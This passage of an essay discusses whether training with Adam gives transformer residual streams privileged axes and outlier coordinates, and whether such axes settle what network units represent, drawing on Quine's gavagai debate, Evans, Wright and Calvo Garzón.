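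This is strong evidence that Adam's choice of coordinates affects what a network learns, not just how the network is written down. By the same criterion, Singh groups the newer methods Muon and Shampoo with gradient descent, and RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor with Adam. The experiment doesn't show that Adam produces special axes in the residual stream.

### Outlier coordinates

The evidence for special axes in the residual stream goes back to Tim Dettmers, who found that certain coordinates in large transformers reached values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this was surprising, because if the stream had no preferred axes, training should spread a large feature over many coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a direction of length 1 would typically have entries with a magnitude of about 1/√1280, or 0.03.

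They looked for outliers in a transformer with 200 million parameters and a stream of that width. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of 128 sequences. Because the threshold of 6 was arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For the coordinates x₁ to x_d of one activation vector, with average μ, it is

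average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)².

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a bell curve, and so do the entries of a sum of many such directions. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected a kurtosis of about 3 if features pointed in random directions.

For example, suppose 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one is 30. The kurtosis is then about 220. A random rotation would spread the 30 over all the coordinates, adding less than 1 to a typical coordinate, and would bring the kurtosis back to about 3. The trained model's kurtosis was likewise far above 3 before its activations were rotated and almost exactly 3 afterward.

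A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule them out, because features could lie along the axes and still have normally distributed activations.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. Because LayerNorm depends on the axes, they replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has a single gain. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

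Another suspect was numerical precision. Computers round numbers, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might reduce the error. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

- In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared once its vectors had been rotated into the axes that the layers' weights used.
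- In the other, each read and write had its own rotation. The stream again had a kurtosis of about 3, and only small tails appeared in the axes of the individual layers.

Both models learned as well as the original, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they need the standard axes for precision. The outliers appeared along the axes in which the program stored the weights, and were large only when the layers shared those axes. Adam keeps its averages in the same axes. Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded that Adam caused the outliers, but allowed that an unidentified mechanism might contribute.

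### Does replacing Adam remove the outliers?

When a transformer with 12 million parameters was trained on simple children's stories with Adam, kurtosis rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value. When the same model was trained using SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, kurtosis stayed close to that value, but training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison with 130-million-parameter models in *From Attention to Activation*. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. This is a better control than SGD because it changes Adam's axes while keeping its adaptive step sizes. Most of their models used a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to every position. Perplexity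 measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Training method | Normalization gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One for all coordinates | Modified | 71 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
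| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One for all coordinates | Ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. The first five rows are strong evidence that Adam's coordinate-wise averages can produce outliers. The last two show that outliers can also have other causes. A separate gain for each coordinate ties training to the axes, even though an engineer can multiply the gains into the next weights afterwards. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can arise without separate gains, but this does not rule out separate gains as another cause.

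The effect of ordinary softmax is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, which don't depend on the stream's axes. Kaul and colleagues found that in longer runs, most of the remaining outliers were at the first position in the text. Heads often give that position most of their attention when nothing else is relevant, a pattern known as an attention sink. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), many researchers attribute attention sinks to softmax. Softmax could therefore explain why the vector at this position grows large, but not why its large values line up with the axes.

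Other studies mostly support a role for the training method. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) links outliers to large step sizes that differ between parameters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which Park and colleagues trained without Adam on a trillion tokens, lacked the usual outliers. Results for fine-tuning are mixed. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. But fine-tuning starts from a trained model, which may already have outliers.

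McClendon and colleagues also suggest how Adam keeps outliers large. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights that write to an outlier coordinate. In Pythia models, the gradient's push in the other direction was only about 0.0001, but offsetting the decay required more than 0.01. Adam divides a gradient by the square root of its average square, which is small when the gradient is small and persistent, so the division can enlarge the gradient greatly. After this division, the push on the outlier coordinates exceeded 0.01, while the push on randomly chosen coordinates stayed near zero.

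It is less clear how much Adam's performance depends on its axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes et al., 2024) found that Adam trained transformers worse under random rotations of the parameter space, although some structured rotations preserved or improved its performance. But models trained with OrthoAdam had almost the same perplexity as those trained with Adam. The two results may differ because OrthoAdam rotates the gradient of each weight matrix separately, so it doesn't mix parameters from different matrices.

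A coordinate can also acquire a function after training has made it an outlier. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that outliers in the last layer can help a model predict frequent words. So the training method may explain why such a feature lies along an axis but not what the feature does.

### Directions defined by what a model computes

A direction can also be special because of its role in the computation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, August 2026 preprint) examines one such direction, the "prediction direction", in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The prediction direction is the row of the unembedding matrix for the word that the model is about to predict. If the model is about to output "Paris", it is the row for "Paris".

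Guda's method first removes the part of each activation vector that lies along the prediction direction. It then finds the directions along which the remainders vary most across a set of prompts. The top few directions form group D, the next few form S, and the rest, usually more than 99% of the dimensions, form F. On one set of short questions, D had an effective dimension of about 4 in the ten instruction-tuned models, with no clear relation to the width of the stream. On a more varied set of prompts, it was about 14.

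Guda tested what these groups do by applying a fixed random rotation within one group at every step while a model generated text. The table gives averages over ten models.

| Directions rotated | First changed word, on average | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.2 | 42.3% |
| S | 5.6 | 8.8% |
| Twelve random directions | 22.9 | 1.5% |

For example, a model was given a story to continue. After a change to D, its reply began with an offer to help and a question about the context. After a change to S, it produced almost the same story with different details.

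These results show that the leading directions matter a great deal, but not that the prediction direction organises them. D varies most by construction and the random directions vary little, so we would expect changes to D to have larger and earlier effects whatever direction the method had removed first. Guda also emphasises that the prediction direction lies 84° to 87° from the axes of greatest variation, but a wide angle is unsurprising in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are usually within about a degree of perpendicular.

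The best evidence for the anchor comes from comparing Guda's method with an ordinary ranking of directions by variation. Vectors were more tightly clustered in D than in F with both methods, but the difference under the ordinary ranking was 80% as large as under Guda's method on the simplest prompts and only 46% as large on the most varied ones. Guda acknowledges that a proper control would anchor the method on a competing or irrelevant word, which nobody has yet tried. Guda also notes that the random directions were an imperfect control, that the interventions covered only one depth, and that in one of the ten models, changing S altered the first word more often than changing D.

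Guda treats a 2026 Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, as concurrent work rather than a foundation. In it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues look for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measure how a small change to the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same and later positions, then average over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Each row of W_U J, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, is the direction for one word or piece of a word.

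Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed the directions, models could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The study calls them "mechanistically privileged" because they interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do. It describes its method as approximate. The method covers only single-token words, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers.

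Neither study identifies a privileged basis in the strict sense. Guda's prediction direction changes with the predicted word, and D, S and F are convenient divisions of a continuum. Gurnee and colleagues have more directions than the stream has dimensions, so many different combinations of them give the same activation.

These directions also don't rule out any compensated rotation. If we rotate the stream by Q and adjust the weights, J becomes QJQᵀ and the rotations cancel in the scores, as they do without J. Each special direction rotates with the activations, so it remains special but has new coordinates. An analyst could use such directions to choose axes. One direction would fix one axis and leave all rotations around it possible. A full set of perpendicular directions would leave only the order and signs of the axes undetermined, but learned directions need not be perpendicular.

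### Special coordinates and random-looking rotations

Outlier coordinates seem to conflict with McCann's finding that the rotations between separately trained Pythia-70m models look random. If Adam favours the same axes in every run, we might expect the models to share their outlier coordinates.

Adam treats all coordinates alike, so it doesn't explain why coordinate 357 becomes an outlier rather than coordinate 110. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, those three were the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 until the end of training. Which coordinates become outliers seems to depend on chance early in training.

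McCann's distance measure cannot detect this kind of alignment. For a rotation Q in d dimensions, the squared distance from no rotation is 2d − 2t, where t is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, t is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance is about √1024 = 32. A reordering that moves every coordinate also has t = 0, so its distance is exactly 32. An average distance of 31.99 is therefore consistent with a random rotation, a pure reordering, or a mixture in which a few outlier coordinates change places and the other directions rotate freely.

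The outliers may also have little influence on the fitted rotation. They are few, and their values change little between inputs, so subtracting the average activation before fitting would remove most of their effect.

The two findings are therefore compatible if only some coordinates are special. They would conflict if Adam aligned nearly every feature with an axis, because two models with the same features should then differ mainly by a reordering of coordinates and some sign flips. Checking the entries of the fitted matrices could show which is the case. The matrix for a reordering with sign flips has one entry of 1 or −1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, whereas the entries of a random rotation in 512 dimensions are typically about 0.04 in size.

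## What does a privileged basis settle about what is represented?

A privileged basis gives researchers a reason to treat a layer's units as candidate vehicles of representation. A ReLU unit is a good candidate because the ReLU function acts on each unit separately. In a residual stream without a privileged basis, a single coordinate is no better a candidate than any other direction.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if the axes are arbitrary, studying single neurons reveals nothing that studying random directions would not. If the axes are privileged, studying single neurons is reasonable, and comparisons that ignore rotation, such as RSA with Euclidean distance, miss real structure. A privileged basis also makes two networks easier to match, because researchers can pair individual units instead of searching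 through every rotation.

The researchers tested 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in another model whose activity correlated with it most strongly on some sentences, then measured the correlation on others. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations. They also used the method to match units with brain scans of people reading the same sentences.

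| What they matched with a model's units | Average correlation, original axes | Average correlation, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of another model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses to 243 other sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, and all 12 models matched both sets of brain responses better before rotation. But the best rotation the researchers found did better still, so they call the axes "partially canonical". Single-neuron studies of these models are therefore reasonable, although a random rotation preserves more than 90% of the average correlation between models.

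A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can still belong to a privileged basis. De Varda and colleagues point out that it may be more selective for some information than a random mixture of neurons would be.

They also distinguish the claim that an axis recurs in other models from the claim that it lines up with an interpretable feature. Researchers can test the first without any idea of what the axis means, but they can test the second only by comparing the axis with something outside the model. For this comparison, the team used labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and people's ratings of how pleasant words are. The original axes again did better than rotated ones. However, a correlation with pleasantness ratings shows only that a unit tracks something associated with pleasantness.

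### One unit and two targets

The 2026 essay *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* gives the example of a computer vision system for which the term "wolf" designates snow. It doesn't describe the system further, but suppose one ReLU unit is active for every photograph of a wolf and no others, and that snow also appears in every photograph of a wolf and no others. Everyone can agree that this unit is the vehicle, since no compensated rotation can mix it with its neighbours. But "wolf" and "snow" are coextensive in this collection, meaning they apply to the same photographs, so the unit's activity fits both.

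New photographs could help show whether the unit responds to wolves or to snow. If it is active for a snowy street and inactive for a wolf on grass, snow triggers it. This evidence comes from the new photographs, not from the unit's having its own axis, and the same test would work for a direction spread over many coordinates.

A single unit's activation can also increase with two different quantities. Suppose a unit is more active the more rings a tree stump has. Older trees have more rings, so the unit is also more active the older the tree was. Knowing which axis to look at doesn't tell us whether the unit represents the number of rings or the tree's age.

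### Why fixed axes don't answer Newman

Privileged axes add to the facts about the vectors that an interpretation has to preserve. Suppose v₀ in the regular ring of days lies on a privileged axis and the other six vectors don't. Turning the ring by one step then no longer preserves all of these facts, so we might hope that only one of the seven order-preserving pairings with the days fits.

To apply this extra requirement, however, we have to choose a property of days that corresponds to lying on the axis.

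| Property of days that we match with lying on the axis | What v₀ stands for |
|---|---|
| Starts the usual working week | Monday |
| Comes first on an American calendar | Sunday |
| Takes its name from the god Thor | Thursday |

Each choice leaves exactly one pairing, but the pairings differ, and the axis gives us no reason to prefer one of them.

Newman's construction uses the same freedom, because it keeps the relations among the vehicles fixed and varies the relation among the targets. Privileged axes let us define V by coordinates, for example as "has a smaller first coordinate than", but they don't restrict H, which relates things outside the network.

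### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

The strongest case that internal structure constrains reference comes from a debate about the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when they see a rabbit. The word might refer to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part, and anyone who points at one points at the other. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which the word refers to, a thesis known as the inscrutability of reference. He still thought we should translate "gavagai" as "rabbit", but only for convenience.

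Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, defends Quine against two critics, Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright. Evans argued that a word's reference must explain how speakers use the word in compound phrases. Suppose the speakers also have a word for "white". They accept "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit but reject it when they see a brown rabbit with a white leg. If "gavagai" applied to any undetached rabbit part, they should accept it in both cases, because the leg is a white rabbit part.

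A defender of Quine can reinterpret the other words used with "gavagai". Christopher Hookway suggested that "white" might mean "part of a white animal" next to "gavagai" and "white" elsewhere. Calvo Garzón notes that "animal" should be "rabbit", because otherwise a white cat would count. This rule fits what the speakers say, but Evans used what happens inside the speaker to argue against such rules.

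He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. A speaker might know 100 separate rules, one for each sentence, or 21 rules, one for each word plus one for combining them. Both sets of rules give every sentence the same meaning. But suppose a stroke destroys the speaker's understanding of "Pete is sad". If the speaker still understands the other 99 sentences, they probably had separate rules. If they also stop understanding every other sentence about Pete or about being sad, they probably had the 21 rules. Similarly, if a single state in the brain underlies every use of "white", Hookway's two-part rule misdescribes the speaker.

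This is a good argument, and researchers can run the equivalent test on a neural network by removing a unit or direction and checking which sentences the network can no longer handle. The test could rule out an interpretation that fits everything the network normally does, but it cannot rule out a deviant interpretation whose rules have the same structure as those of the standard interpretation.

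### A scheme with one per cent left out

Calvo Garzón constructs an interpretation of this kind. Its two main rules are:

1. "Gavagai" applies to x if and only if x is an undetached part that makes up 99% of a rabbit.
2. "White" followed by a noun applies to x if and only if x is white and the noun applies to x.

The standard interpretation has the same second rule, and its first rule differs only in the condition that x is a rabbit. Evans's test therefore can't separate the two interpretations.

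The deviant scheme handles the brown rabbit correctly, because the white leg is too small to be 99% of a rabbit and any part that is large enough is mostly brown. A white rabbit has a white part that large, so speakers should accept "white gavagai", as they do.

A single rabbit has indefinitely many 99% parts, depending on which 1% we leave out, so "two gavagai" would otherwise be true of one rabbit. Calvo Garzón therefore also interprets "two" as "two non-overlapping". Two 99% parts of the same rabbit must share at least 98% of it, so non-overlapping ones come from different rabbits. "Exactly two gavagai" is then true when there are exactly two rabbits. The new meaning of "two" also works for roses and stones, so this scheme doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of thing.

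The match isn't quite perfect. Suppose a thing counts as white if at least 99% of its surface is white. A rabbit that is 98.5% white and 1.5% brown doesn't count. But if we leave out two-thirds of the brown fur, the remaining part is 98.5/99, or about 99.5%, white. So "white gavagai" is false here under the standard scheme but true under the deviant one. This mismatch is minor, because "white" is too vague for speakers to draw such a precise line, and leaving out less of the rabbit would make the mismatch smaller.

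### Wright's criterion of psychological simplicity

In 1997, Wright offered another way to exclude deviant schemes. A speaker needs the concept of a rabbit to have the concept of an undetached rabbit part, but can have the concept of a rabbit without that of an undetached part. A scheme that interprets "gavagai" as referring to rabbit parts therefore credits speakers with more concepts than they need. Wright held that the correct scheme is the one requiring the simpler set of concepts. He was arguing against Hookway's proposal, but Calvo Garzón accepts that the argument would also count against the 99% scheme.

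The criterion must apply only to the concepts behind a language's basic words. English speakers can say "99% rabbit part", which the deviant scheme interprets as "99% part of a 99% rabbit part", and so on indefinitely. Calvo Garzón argues that the two schemes therefore assign speakers the same concepts overall.

He thinks the criterion would have support if the brain used a language of thought. On this hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor championed, thinking consists of operations on internal symbols that combine like words, and each symbol stays the same across thoughts. The internal phrase for a 99% rabbit part would then contain the symbol for a rabbit, as the English phrase contains the word "rabbit". The extra complexity that Wright objects to would be a physical difference between brain states.

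Calvo Garzón argues that a recurrent network gives the criterion no such support. His example is a network that Jeff Elman trained in the early 1990s to predict the next word in simple sentences. It learned from 10,000 sentences made from 8 nouns, 12 verbs, the word "who" and a full stop. Its activation vector for a word varied with the context. For instance, its vectors for the words shared by "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase" differed between the two phrases, which let it track whether "chases" or "chase" should come next.

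Calvo Garzón considers a hypothetical network, similar to Elman's, that processes phrases about rabbits. Its vector for "rabbit" in "white rabbit" would differ from its vector for the same word in "white 99% undetached rabbit part". He concludes that the two phrases don't share an internal symbol, so neither concept contains the other and simplicity favours neither scheme.

Calvo Garzón considers the objection that vectors for the same word lie close together. In another of Elman's networks, 27,454 activation vectors fell into groups for 29 words, so perhaps the whole group for "rabbit" could serve as the shared symbol. He replies that such a group is a researcher's abstraction. Only the individual vectors have effects, and they keep details of their context. He cites a network that learned sequences of letters from a small grammar. With three hidden units, its vectors formed one group for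 each state of the grammar. With fifteen, they also recorded how the network had reached some of those states, although it didn't need this information to predict the next letter.

The reply is right about groups, but it doesn't rule out a component that their members share. All the vectors for "rabbit" could have the same component along one direction, and later weights could respond to that component in every context. De Varda and colleagues mention that researchers can already steer language models by adding or subtracting such directions. A component that was present whenever a model processed "rabbit" and always had the same effect would be much like a symbol in a language of thought. Whether current models have many such components is an empirical question that we can't settle by studying Elman's small network.

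### Would a privileged basis restore the criterion?

Wright and Calvo Garzón were not debating privileged bases, so applying their arguments to such bases extends the debate. The closest remark is a footnote in which Calvo Garzón says that networks with a single unit for each concept would provide evidence for Wright's criterion. A privileged basis makes single units better candidates for vehicles of representation, so it might seem to help Wright.

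A privileged basis isn't enough by itself to keep a representation the same across contexts. Calvo Garzón says the networks he relies on use sigmoid units, and Godfrey and colleagues showed that only reorderings of the units can pass through a sigmoid. The hidden layers of those networks therefore already have a privileged basis, but their vectors for words are still spread over many units and vary with context. A privileged basis isn't necessary either, because a direction that recurs in every context could run across many coordinates of a residual stream that can be freely rotated.

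To give Wright the best case, suppose a network has one unit each for "rabbit", "99%", "undetached" and "part". The phrase "99% undetached rabbit part" activates all four, so its vehicle contains the vehicle for "rabbit". But we labelled these units using the standard scheme, and the deviant scheme can interpret the same units differently.

| Active units | Standard scheme | Deviant scheme |
|---|---|---|
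| The "rabbit" unit | A rabbit | A 99% part of a rabbit |
| All four units | A 99% part of a rabbit | A 99% part of a 99% part of a rabbit |

Both schemes assign one unit to the word and four to the phrase. The network's structure shows which vehicle is simpler, but not that the simpler vehicle stands for a rabbit. The same is true of symbols in a language of thought, so Calvo Garzón may concede too much when he says that such a language would favour the standard scheme.

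Wright could reply that his criterion concerns concepts, however many units they take up, and that nobody could think about 99% parts of rabbits without being able to think about rabbits. This is plausible for people, who would have to explain the idea of such a part using the idea of a rabbit. But it is a claim about what having a concept requires, and a privileged basis is not evidence for it.

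Even if the standard scheme is simpler, it doesn't follow that simplicity makes it correct. Suppose one theory of a burglary involves one burglar and another involves three. Simplicity may be a reason to believe the first, but the number of people who broke in determines whether it is true. Quine denies that there is any corresponding fact about what "gavagai" refers to. If he is right, simplicity can't be evidence that a translation is correct, and only makes it more convenient.

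Someone could answer that simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation correct, much as Lewis held that natural relations count for more than unnatural ones. But that is a theory of reference that needs its own defence, and finding that a network's concepts line up with its axes would not establish it.

### The causal role of a privileged direction

Another reply is that privileged directions often do something distinctive. The wolf unit, for example, might make the classifier output "wolf", and removing the unit might stop that output. These effects plausibly help determine what the unit represents. But then what it represents depends on how the network uses it, and we can describe that use without mentioning a basis.

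A compensated rotation changes a direction's coordinates but not its effect, just as it left the readings taken from the ring of days unchanged. To see this for any direction d, let F(h) be the output that later layers compute from an activation vector h. We can measure the effect of d by adding it to h and seeing how far the output moves, which gives F(h + d) − F(h). After a compensated rotation Q, the later layers compute a function F′ with F′(Qh) = F(h) for every h. The effect of the rotated direction is therefore

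F′(Qh + Qd) − F′(Qh) = F(h + d) − F(h),

which is the same.

A ReLU layer doesn't allow this rotation, but we can still describe the wolf unit's role as being active for photographs of wolves and raising the score for "wolf". *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) links "grandmother neurons", units that each respond to one particular thing, to design choices rather than to deep learning in general. A network with a different design could give the wolf unit's role to a direction across many units, and it would be strange if it failed to represent wolves for that reason alone.

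Knowing a component's causal role inside a system can also leave open what it represents. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islanders and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can take one islander's place. Suppose a single nerve cell in the octopus responds to the signal for "coconut", and the octopus needs that cell to reply about coconuts. We would know which cell to study and what it does, but inside the octopus the cell only helps to turn some signals into others. Whether it represents coconuts or only the signal depends on whether the islanders' use of the signal helps determine what the cell represents.

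Even contact with the world may not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Calvo Garzón imagines a speaker searching an overgrown orchard to find out whether exactly two gavagai live there. The speaker has to find one, find another and check that there isn't a third. Each step works equally well for rabbits and for non-overlapping 99% parts of rabbits, since nobody can find one without the other. An account based on use would therefore need to explain why the speaker's success depends on rabbits and not on those parts.
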